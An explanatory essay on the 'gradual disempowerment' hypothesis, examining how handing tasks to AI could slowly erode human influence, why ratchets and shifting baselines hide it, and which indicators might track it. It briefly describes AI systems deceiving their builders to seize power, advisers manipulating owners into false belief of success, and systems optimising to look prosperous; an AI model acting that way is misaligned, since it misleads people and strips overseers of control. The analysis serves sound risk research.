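# Gradual disempowerment: why a slow loss of human influence is hard to detect, and which measurements could track it

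## What gradual disempowerment means and what would count as evidence of it

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture by handing one task after another to artificial intelligence (AI), without any AI system seizing power or any single event marking the loss. Human influence here means how much people's wishes and actions change what large social systems produce. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a possible future and offer no measurement showing that the loss has begun. They published another version, *Position* (2025), at a machine-learning conference that July. It is by its title a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting results. The general press has since covered the hypothesis, for instance in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario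 you've never heard of* (2026).

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system deceives the people who built it and then seizes an advantage that nobody can undo. Much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, aims to prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this work is not enough, because even obedient systems can replace workers, officials and artists. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a gradual loss of human influence is. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, calls the problem potentially very important in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, but says it is very uncertain about the odds.

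### The argument in six steps

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems are at present fairly well aligned with people, in the sense that they broadly reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things maintain this alignment: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
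3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Existing systems already reward some things that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do, and so widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it elsewhere.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme case they could not keep themselves alive.

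A café illustrates the difference between the two supports in step 2. Explicit control is people deliberately steering a system by buying, voting or striking. If a customer dislikes the café's new beans and goes elsewhere, the café, the roaster and eventually the grower lose sales. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs their work, taxes or cooperation, even if they never try to steer it. The café depends on a barista, a lorry driver and a bookkeeper, so it has to pay them enough to live on and treat them well enough that they come back. The government taxes their wages, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

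Now suppose machines do the brewing, the driving and the bookkeeping. The coffee gets cheaper and the customer can still walk out, so explicit control looks intact. But the supply chain no longer needs workers, and if the customer has also lost wages to automation, their threat to spend money elsewhere is only as strong as their remaining income. Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because people have never seen its absence. Even regimes that murdered their citizens needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, and tended to collapse when they failed to feed them. So there is no clean historical test of what a state or an economy does once it can run without people, and step 3 rests on reasoning about incentives.

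Step 1 is also open to dispute, because the systems it calls fairly well aligned also produce wars and pollution. 80,000 Hours defends the claim as one about the net result, since people have over time become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that if today's alignment is weaker than assumed, everything built on that assumption needs to be re-examined, including any policy meant to preserve that alignment.

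### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry predates the term "gradual disempowerment". Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that machine learning would help people pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, far more than the things those measures stand for. He expected people to get richer for a while as they lost influence over society's direction, perhaps with no clear moment when they agreed that something had gone wrong. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified risks to society by who is accountable for them, starting with harms for which no one in particular is responsible. They illustrated these with a story about a "production web", in which companies adopt software that manages their staff, then automate fully because slower rivals fail. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing trade in a closed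 loop that needs no human work. Average quality of life improves in almost every country during this process. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished a decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event destroys humanity or cripples it beyond recovery, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes a collapse.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require AI systems that come to seek influence for themselves, which are the concern of the second half of Christiano's essay. It also does not require the trigger in Kasirzadeh's account. Everyone would see an accumulative collapse when it came, but the economy might grow throughout gradual disempowerment, so an observer who waited for a crisis could wait too long.

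### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but have less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs such as food and shelter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) presents this distinction alongside three mechanisms from Bales (2024): domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where AI systems undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Relative disempowerment looks most like disenfranchisement, under which people could still be very comfortable.

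Absolute disempowerment would show up in ordinary statistics, since governments already count hunger, homelessness and deaths, but relative disempowerment would not. Christiano contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources, and only the first is easy to measure. Suppose a household's real income doubles in ten years because AI has made most goods cheap. Over the same decade, the town council, the employer and the bank hand their decisions to systems. Nobody in the household can contest those decisions, and the councillors no longer understand the systems well enough to change them. The household's measured welfare has improved while its influence has fallen. Similarly, many of Europe's landed aristocrats stayed rich during industrialisation while their political influence declined.

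No indicator can settle whether relative disempowerment would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours concedes that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage expertly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that the verdict depends partly on value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. Measurements also need to distinguish between groups of people, because the first firms and politicians to adopt AI may gain power from it. A single figure for "human influence" could therefore hold steady while most people's share of it shrank.

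### What to measure, and how a measurement can mislead

Kulveit and colleagues call for monitoring in all three systems, and propose these metrics:

- For the economy, they want to go beyond the labour share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. They suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, the scale of AI spending without human supervision, and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people.
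- For culture, they would count the proportion of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates, track how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are, and study how the transmission of culture changes.
- For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for people's inability to understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and propaganda; and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes.

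Most of these metrics measure what AI does. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring whether people can still change anything, but it is among the hardest to quantify.

A deeper difficulty, which Kulveit and colleagues admit, is that there is no external reference point for judging a system's alignment. To check a society, one would have to compare what it produces with what its members want, but the economy, the schools and the media help to form those wants. A population that had grown up on AI-made entertainment might sincerely report perfect satisfaction with it. The concept is also loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the hypothesis to the armed forces and concludes that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

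Nobody can yet measure human influence directly, so tracking it requires indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. An indicator can fail by changing when influence has not (a false alarm) or by staying the same when influence has changed (a miss).

Counts of how much work people hand over to AI can easily raise false alarms, because handing over work often leaves people with more power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, notes that even if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would welcome the help. The post suggests pairing such counts with interviews and other social research on the people who use AI in that way.

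Research on individual users faces the same ambiguity. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with AI assistants for "situational disempowerment", which includes cases where a person comes away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. The paper evaluates deference by what it leads to, and does not treat it as a sign of disempowerment or a problem in itself. It also treats the condition that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural than anything that happens within a conversation. A change in the number of troubling conversations could therefore be weak evidence of a change in human influence over the economy or the state. The paper does raise a possible link, however. If teams of people and AI systems produce work that reflects human values less well, but still outcompete people working alone, the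 distortion could spread through economically and culturally important work.

Misses are more worrying for this hypothesis, since formal arrangements can remain in place after people lose the influence those arrangements once gave them. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. A register of share ownership would record no change. Elections could also continue with high turnout after officials had lost the ability to alter the AI systems that run public services. Some indicators may even improve because AI systems optimise for them directly. Christiano expects automated systems to optimise easily measured goals, including "appear to be prosperous". If they do, good economic figures would be weak evidence that all was well.

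### Three claims that need different evidence

AI use could spread without reducing human influence, and human influence could fall in a way that people can still reverse, though it is easy to assume that each step implies the next.

Surveys, sales figures and usage records are direct evidence of how far AI has spread, but they provide little evidence about human influence. Showing that influence is falling would require evidence that a vote, a strike, a boycott or a manager's instruction now changes outcomes less than it used to. For example, two hospitals where AI drafts every treatment plan could report the same level of AI use even though doctors had more influence in one than in the other. In the first, doctors might reject a tenth of the drafts, and the patients would get different treatment as a result. In the second, rejecting a draft might mean an hour of paperwork and an awkward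 meeting, so nobody would do it.

Irreversibility asks for more again. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment by two conditions: people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, and they permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, which is letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise have made, meets neither condition by itself, because people may keep the right to revise the arrangement and the ability to replace the system. To keep the conditions apart the authors use two quantities. The first, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. The second is a probability,

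$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^c \mid F),$$

where $F$ is some specified process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful agency, and the superscript $c$ marks the event that this loss does not happen. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is thus the chance that people keep their agency or get it back, given that the process takes place.

People might have very little influence in some decade (low $H$) and still have a very good chance of regaining control (high $Q$). They might also have a good deal of influence today while making commitments that will be very hard to undo (high $H$, low $Q$). Every indicator in the list above is at best a rough guide to $H$, and nobody has a calibrated scale for it, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. Even a long period of low influence would not prove that the loss is permanent without an explanation of why people would remain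 unable to regain control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would hinder it, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the process may change course or reverse. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that companies which profit from replacing people would use the proceeds to shape policy and public opinion, the means by which people might resist. Attempts at reversal would be better evidence on this disagreement than any count of AI use. Researchers could measure how often firms succeed when they try to take a function back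 from an AI system, how often legislatures' restrictions hold, and what each attempt costs.

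## How individually sensible steps add up and become hard to reverse

Humans could lose influence without anyone intending it if each handover to AI benefits the person who makes it and spreads the harm over everyone else. Small steps could add up this way, but people could also undo them one at a time, so the hypothesis needs a ratchet to explain why the loss would last. A ratchet is a process in which a step is easier to take than to undo, so temporary pressures leave lasting changes.

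### How small gains add up to a shared loss

Suppose 100 firms each decide whether to delegate some of their work to AI. A firm that does so gains $3 million a year, but each adoption also costs every firm, including the adopter, $50,000 a year, perhaps because laid-off workers buy less. A firm that adopts alone therefore gains a net $2.95 million a year.

If $n$ firms have adopted, each adopter has gained $3 - 0.05n$ and each holdout has lost $0.05n$. Whatever the others do, a firm is 2.95 better off with AI than without it, so all 100 adopt, and each ends at $3 - 5 = -2$. Adopters stay ahead until the sixtieth adoption, so until then they can truthfully report that they have gained from AI. But the group loses from the start, because each adoption gives the adopter 3 and takes a total of 5 from all 100 firms, including the adopter. Once all have adopted, a firm that gives up AI on its own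 falls from −2 to −4.95.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive this result from a model of layoffs and consumer spending. Automating a task saves a firm $s$. It also costs the sector $\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$ in sales, where $w$ is the displaced worker's wage, $\lambda$ is the fraction of income that workers spend in the sector, and $\eta$ is the fraction of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or transfers. With $N$ identical firms, each bears only $\ell/N$ of the sales lost through its own layoffs. If integration gets harder as automation proceeds, at a rate $k$, the fraction of tasks that each firm automates and the fraction that would maximise their joint profit are

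$$\alpha_{\text{own}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k},$$

provided both lie between 0 and 1. The 100 firms above are the case where $s = 3$, $\ell = 5$, $N = 100$ and integration is free, so that firms automate everything or nothing. For a milder case, suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and they recover 30% of their lost pay. A large number of small firms would then automate twice as much as is good for them jointly. A monopolist would not overshoot, because it would bear the whole loss itself. Foresight does not help competing firms, since adopting is the best choice even for a firm that knows exactly what the others will do.

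The result depends heavily on $\eta$. If displaced workers recover all their pay, firms no longer automate too much, and if they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think firms automate too much in most economies, because workers laid off in the past have had large and lasting losses of earnings. Their model counts only profits and wages, so applying it to human influence means assuming that each handover slightly reduces people's say over what happens, and that whoever makes the handover doesn't take that loss into account either.

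In his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a hundred consumers' separate choices can lead the market to make a large change that the same people might have rejected in a vote (quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, 2016). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers took the plane, the bus or the car in good weather and relied on the train in bad weather. No single trip endangered the railway, but together they left it with too little revenue, and it withdrew the service. Kahn suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year to keep the trains running. He reckoned he would have pledged more than he had been spending on tickets, but nobody had offered him a way to pay for keeping the railway open.

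### When a step forward does not come undone

Firms in the adoption game can stop using AI whenever it no longer benefits them. If the gain from AI fell from 3 to zero, every firm would be 0.05 better off without it, and all of them would drop it. Travellers in the Ithaca railway example could likewise switch back from the bus to the train while the train was still running, but once the service had closed, they could not restart it, however many of them individually changed their minds.

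A hypothetical firm's gain from using AI swings between −2 and +2 as prices and demand change. Installing the system is disruptive, so the firm adopts it only when the gain exceeds 1. Going back would mean rehiring and retraining, so the firm reverts only when the gain falls below −4. The firm adopts AI on the first upswing, when the gain passes 1. After that, the gain repeatedly drops to −2 but never below −4, so the firm keeps using AI even though its average gain over the whole cycle is zero.

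Adoption acts as a ratchet only when ordinary swings in the gain are large enough to make the firm adopt but too small to make it revert. If this firm were willing to revert at −1, it would adopt and revert in every cycle. If it needed a gain of 3 to adopt, it would never switch in either direction, and that inertia would protect existing human jobs as readily as installed software. Whether adoption is irreversible therefore depends on the size of the shocks. A tax of slightly more than 2 during a trough would push this firm's gain below −4 and make it revert. If the tax then lapsed, the firm would adopt the AI again in the next upswing.

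Adoption can also run in one direction without a ratchet. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that divides work between people and AI to minimise risk-adjusted cost. If human costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible, then once an AI system becomes cheaper than a particular worker, the organisation never returns to that worker. It stays with AI only because going back would cost more, so better-trained workers, riskier AI or new regulation could change its choice. Adoption figures would rise in much the same way with or without a ratchet, and an observer could tell the difference only after the gain from AI had fallen, by seeing whether firms went back.

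### Why going back can cost more

Skills fade when people stop using them, but it is less clear whether they return. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people's adaptive capacity as a stock that has a stable high level and a stable low one, and that heavy use of AI reduces. If capacity is below a threshold when the AI is withdrawn, it keeps falling to zero, and recovery takes direct spending on training or some other temporary help. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), learning depends on the product $H(1-D)$, where $H$ is human capability and $D$ is the rate of delegation, both between 0 and 1. Someone with no skill left ($H = 0$) therefore learns nothing even after the AI is removed, but any remaining skill starts to grow again. The models therefore give different predictions for what is probably the most important case, a profession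 that is badly out of practice but still has some skill.

Professions also need new entrants. Imagine a law firm where trainees take seven years to learn to run a case. It stops recruiting them for five years because AI drafts the documents, then starts again. The first new trainees won't be ready for another seven years, and the firm will have a five-year gap in its ranks whatever it pays them. It could fill the gap by hiring from competitors, unless they had all stopped training too. Each firm that cuts trainee posts therefore makes reversal harder for the others, much as each adopter in the game imposed a small loss on everyone.

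When people expect a task to be automated, firms have less reason to train anyone for it and students have less reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it can start before AI is able to do the work. The resulting shortage of skilled workers makes automation more attractive, so expecting automation helps to bring it about. But shortages also raise the pay of the workers who remain, and that should draw some students back. Which effect is stronger will depend on how long the training takes and how confident students are that the higher pay will last.

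Organisations lose procedures as well as skills. An official who handles cases in person can relax a rule when it produces an absurd result, but once the rule is in software, someone has to redesign the system to make the same exception. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces six American welfare systems over time and argues that they drift easily from helping claimants towards policing them. Officials can cite money saved and fraud detected in a budget request, but harm prevented is harder to show. In Michigan, an administrative decision in 2013 introduced a system called MiDAS for unemployment benefits, which automatically attributed fraud to roughly 40,000 people. Undoing the damage took a legal settlement and new legislation in 2017, a state supreme court ruling in 2022 and a $20 million settlement in 2024.

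Dedyaev estimates that the reversal took nine years. That overstates how long it takes to switch a system off, because the later years were spent largely on compensating the victims. Dedyaev also coded all six cases alone and chose each for its role in the argument, and the records are most complete for cases that led to a public fight. Even so, Michigan is a documented case in which officials took a step quickly and courts and legislators needed years to correct it.

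Dependence on a supplier works in a similar way. If a town council's planning records are in one company's format and its staff know only that company's tools, leaving means converting the records and retraining the staff while planning applications keep arriving. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) describes a similar ratchet in digital infrastructure, where the cost of dismantling is, or seems, far higher than the benefit. The council may stay with its supplier because leaving would cost more than it is worth, or because it wrongly believes so.

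### An older ratchet, and how it fared when tested

Economists have debated a similar ratchet in the growth of government. Higgs argues in *Government Growth* that the state expands during wars and depressions and never fully shrinks back. American government spending was 7.5% of GDP in 1913, 12.1% in 1920, 19.7% in 1937 and 27% in 1960. Emergency powers remained in statutes and court rulings, and New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. Higgs also considers a change in beliefs important, as many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 came to accept it after fifteen years of depression and war.

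Government was already growing before these crises, so to show a ratchet, spending must have stayed above the level the earlier trend would have reached, not just above its pre-crisis level. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American data from 1800 onwards and found apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression stood out clearly. Both coincided with a rise in the underlying growth rate of spending, and he thought this rise was what really needed explaining.

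*The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2010) used 207 years of Swedish data and 177 years of British data to test whether government's share of the economy rises more in bad times than it falls in good ones. It found no consistent evidence of this. Postwar Britain did show an asymmetry, but it came from spending that grew quickly in good times. The share can also fall, as it did in Sweden, from 60% in 1980 to 54.3% in 2006. *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2019) found more support for the theory. In a panel of 69 countries, there was some evidence that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whichever party governs afterwards.

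Defenders of Higgs can reply that spending is the wrong measure. Higgs himself says that it tracks the scope of government only roughly, and a rent-control law widens that scope but costs the treasury very little. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Anyone who proposes a ratchet in AI adoption faces the same choice of what to measure. Spending on AI is easy to count but could rise for ordinary reasons, while the powers and habits that would persist are much harder to track over time.

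### How a loss in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, government and culture spread harm as easily as they allow government to correct the economy or public opinion to correct government. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and grow richer under the resulting rules. Policy also affects culture, for example through what schools teach and what the media are allowed to publish, and culture affects what voters ask for.

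Mutual reinforcement does not by itself mean a runaway process. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose over the economy costs them $a$ units of influence over politics, and each unit lost in politics costs them $b$ more in the economy. An initial economic loss of 1 then grows to

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is between 0 and 1. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the total is 1.33, which is unpleasant but limited. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3. Once $ab$ reaches 1, the loss has no limit short of losing everything. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate these numbers. The resistance that Jedlička accuses them of neglecting could even make $a$ negative: if layoffs drove people to organise and vote, an economic loss would increase their political influence, and with $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.5$ the original loss would shrink to 0.8.

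Protecting people from one loss of influence can expose them to another. Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the government taxes the AI's owners to pay everyone an income. People would have money to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer relies on taxing their work and can threaten to cut the payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the state must now keep the economy aligned with people while its own alignment is weakening. They see the same danger in asking the state to protect people from AI-made culture, since it would gain power over how citizens understand the world. Many pensioners already live largely on state payments, and politicians still court their votes. This is weak evidence that people would keep their influence if AI did most of the work, because today's pensions come from an economy that runs on human work.

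The economy may also limit how quickly automation can proceed. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), workers' savings fund part of further automation, so automation that cuts wages too quickly reduces its own funding. This limit disappears at "breakaway", when income from machines and AI generates enough saving to fund continued automation. Workers' savings are then no longer needed, which removes one economic reason to keep workers solvent. Breakaway need not make anyone poorer, though. In the model, adding more AI labour lowers total wages if it substitutes closely for human work and raises them if it does not.

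### Steps that people have taken back

In 2026 the school districts of New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on student use of generative AI. These decisions are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the ratchet, in which every step is permanent.

Schools could go back with little rebuilding because they still had teachers, classrooms and books. An insurer that had closed its claims department would have to spend much more. A school district can also decide for all its students at once, whereas a parent acting alone might worry that a child without AI would fall behind classmates who had it. It is unclear from the announcements how many students will comply, particularly at home, and either district could lift its ban later. The announcements also cover only students' use of AI, not how teachers and administrators use it.

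Regulation can do for firms what a district does for families. In the adoption game, a tax of 4.95 on each adoption would make every firm bear the full cost of its choice, and none would adopt. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only this kind of tax eliminates the excess automation in their model. A universal basic income would cushion people but, like a tax on profits, would not change firms' incentives. Retraining helps by raising $\eta$. If AI creates enough well-paid new tasks for people, as earlier technologies often eventually did, the excess disappears without a tax.

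Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that limits AI may fall behind countries that do not. This worry is strongest for exporters and armies, and weaker for schools, welfare offices and courts, which have few foreign competitors. Washington State, one of Dedyaev's cases, passed ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022 that moved its support system towards helping young people leaving foster care, and neither law needed a scandal or a long lawsuit.

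### What a ratchet requires

For a ratchet in AI adoption to exist at all, some conditions must hold:

- Ordinary swings in costs and demand are large enough to make organisations adopt AI and too small to make them give it up.
- The cost of going back stays high for as long as the pressure lasts. If firms keep training people, or can change suppliers cheaply, the ratchet slips.
- Nobody with authority over the whole group orders the reversal or pays for it.

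The loss of human influence works like a ratchet only if people's inability to change outcomes persists. Permanent use of AI is not enough by itself.

Other parts of the argument are assumptions. The claim that lost skills will not regrow rests here on models that disagree about when regrowth is possible. Losses in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another without limit only if the links between all three were strong and resistance was weak, and nobody has measured either. The argument also often relies on the assumption that AI can only make reversal harder. AI might make it easier, for instance by teaching people skills they have lost or by converting a council's records so that the council can leave its supplier, though the council would then need AI's help to become less dependent on it.

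## Why slow losses of influence go unnoticed

People can try to reverse a loss of influence only after they notice it. Several things could keep them from noticing for years, and researchers have studied some of these in other slow declines, such as those of fish stocks and democracies.

### Prosperity can hide a relative loss

A relative loss of influence need not lower anyone's income, so nothing prompts people to look for it. Sudden political losses tend to show up more clearly in economic data than slow ones. *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, reports that GDP per person falls by roughly 10% to 14% in the decade after a coup. An analysis in Stanford Social Innovation Review looked at countries downgraded between 2013 and 2024 by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. Their scores for economic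 opportunity changed less than most of their other scores, so anyone watching only the economy would have seen little. The same analysis found that low economic opportunity was the best predictor of later backsliding in free countries, so prosperity may also protect democracy.

Smaller losses of influence can also be pleasant or invisible. Users tend to rate disempowering conversations with AI highly, and when a firm never advertises a job, there is no dismissal to notice.

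### Formal authority can outlast real authority

An official who signs whatever a system recommends still has the legal power to refuse. Suppose a benefits officer approves 9,990 of the 10,000 recommendations she receives in a year. Her approval rate could be the same whether the system is almost always right or she has stopped checking. Her employer could find out which by slipping in 50 recommendations with known errors. Rejecting 45 of them would show that she still makes the decisions, while rejecting only two would show that the system makes them.

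Courts raise the same difficulty. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), in *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding*, describe how the Human Rights Foundation classifies political regimes. They ask whether the outcome is uncertain when a court reviews the government's actions. Singapore holds elections and people may see its courts as efficient, but its judges rarely, if ever, rule against the government in politically sensitive cases. The foundation therefore calls Singapore a hybrid authoritarian regime, while the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy. In Mexico, the government attacks judges publicly, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly ruled against it. A law-abiding government would also win most of its cases, so the test only works on cases the government should have lost.

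A right to complain may even help to hide a loss of influence. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines a public register of objections to AI decisions. People see that their objections are recorded and reviewed, and don't notice that almost none succeed. The number of complaints would look healthy, so the problem would show only in the success rate.

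### Each generation starts from a different baseline

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of scientists in his field takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses against them. He called this "shifting baseline syndrome". Suppose human influence falls by 1% a year, and three people observe it in turn, each over a 30-year career. By the end, 60% of it has gone, but each observer has seen a loss of only about 26% from their own starting point.

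AI may spread too quickly for people to forget in this way, since many people who remember life before it will be alive for decades. Organisations forget faster. For example, a clerk who joins an insurer two years after it automated pricing has never seen a colleague there set a price.

Baselines can also shift in the other direction. If standards rise over time, a society that has not changed will appear to be getting worse. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues write in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the experts who rate the years from 1789 to 1920 tend to be somewhat less strict than those who rate recent years, probably because they have a different frame of reference. V-Dem adjusts for this statistically, and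 since 2020 it has also asked new experts to rate selected earlier years.

### Institutions respond to incidents

Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises before slow, structural risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems which compete for attention will make it worse. They promote alarming events, and governments move money and staff to deal with them. Specialists in slow risks leave or get reassigned. With fewer people able to judge what the AI recommends, the government delegates more to it. Sahoo models this as

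$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t),$$

where $C_t$ is people's capacity to contest AI recommendations in year $t$, $D_t$ is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and $u_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's values of $\delta = 0.08$ and $\alpha = 0.09$, an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 6% left after 15 years.

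Sahoo reports that capacity falls past a point of no return after 8 to 50 years under all the values tried. But the equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and the irreversibility is an assumption. Sahoo also cites US budget figures as confirmation, but they cannot be right, because they imply that $150 billion was about 86% of federal spending in 2007. The paper is best read as a theoretical argument.

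Institutions can respond to slow change when somebody measures it and has a duty to act. Central banks, for example, change interest rates when inflation moves by a few tenths of a percentage point. Inflation has a monthly figure, an official target and an institution responsible for meeting it, but human influence has none of these.

### No untouched society for comparison

Researchers who study democracy can compare countries that are declining with countries that are not. Knutsen and colleagues found that, on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. AI is reaching most countries at about the same time, so the best available comparison is between countries that use it heavily and countries that use it lightly. That comparison would miss any effect AI has on both groups. For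 example, people in a country that bans AI from its courts may still watch AI-made films and trade with firms that AI largely runs.

### Democratic backsliding as a slow political loss

Democratic backsliding, in which a state weakens or removes the institutions that keep it democratic, is the best-studied case of slow political loss. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in 2016 that coups and blatant election fraud had become less common, and that backsliding now often takes the form of "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one at a time, usually by legal means such as new laws and court appointments. Milan Svolik found that such takeovers, as opposed to military coups, accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, about 90%.

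Individual laws can look harmless even as people lose influence. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele coined the word "Frankenstate" for the system a government creates by combining rules that work well enough elsewhere but do harm together. Someone who checks each law separately against a list of good practices will find little wrong. Her main example was Hungary, where parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which sounds like a routine pension reform. It also gave the main say in choosing judges to one official, whom the governing party's majority elected. Together, the two changes let that official fill many senior posts at once.

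AI could produce similar combinations of changes. An agency might let an AI system draft its decisions, halve its review staff to save money, and shorten the deadline for appeals. An auditor who examined each change separately could approve all three, even though together they would leave hardly anyone able to get a wrong decision overturned.

### Expert judgement against countable facts

In 2024 political scientists argued over whether the world as a whole was becoming less democratic. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that most of the evidence came from experts' judgements, such as their answers when V-Dem asks them to rate how free and fair an election was. Little and Meng looked instead at facts that take little judgement to record, and found few signs of a global decline:

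- Ruling parties lost elections about as often as before, with no clear trend after 2000.
- Winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend.
- Jailings of journalists had risen since about 2000, but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008.

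An index combining 12 measures, mostly about elections, was almost as high in 2020 as it had ever been, while expert-based scores had declined modestly over the decade.

Little and Meng gave two possible explanations for the gap between the experts' scores and the counts. Experts may all read the same alarming news and become harsher together, in which case the average score combines the real change with the change in harshness. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are consistently harsh or lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Alternatively, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss. Little and Meng thought that harsher experts explained at least some of the gap, because leaders who had become better at tilting elections should have been winning more of them, and they were not.

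Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that the counts mostly covered elections, while recent backsliding had mostly happened elsewhere. In V-Dem's own data, scores for free expression, censorship and the treatment of civil society were among those that fell most often, and scores for elections fell least. If experts had just become more pessimistic in general, all the scores should have fallen together. Knutsen and colleagues also argued that leaders who want to look democratic avoid abuses that are easy to count, so countable facts become less informative over time. For example, researchers once suggested checking the pattern of digits in official election results for signs of fraud, but a regime that knows about the test can fake a better pattern.

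Countable facts also require judgement. In the elections database that supplied several of Little and Meng's measures, two people coding the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% of the time on the question with the least agreement. A fact can also be easy to agree on but useless as a measure. Anyone can check that North Korea has "Democratic" in its official name, but that doesn't show that the country is democratic.

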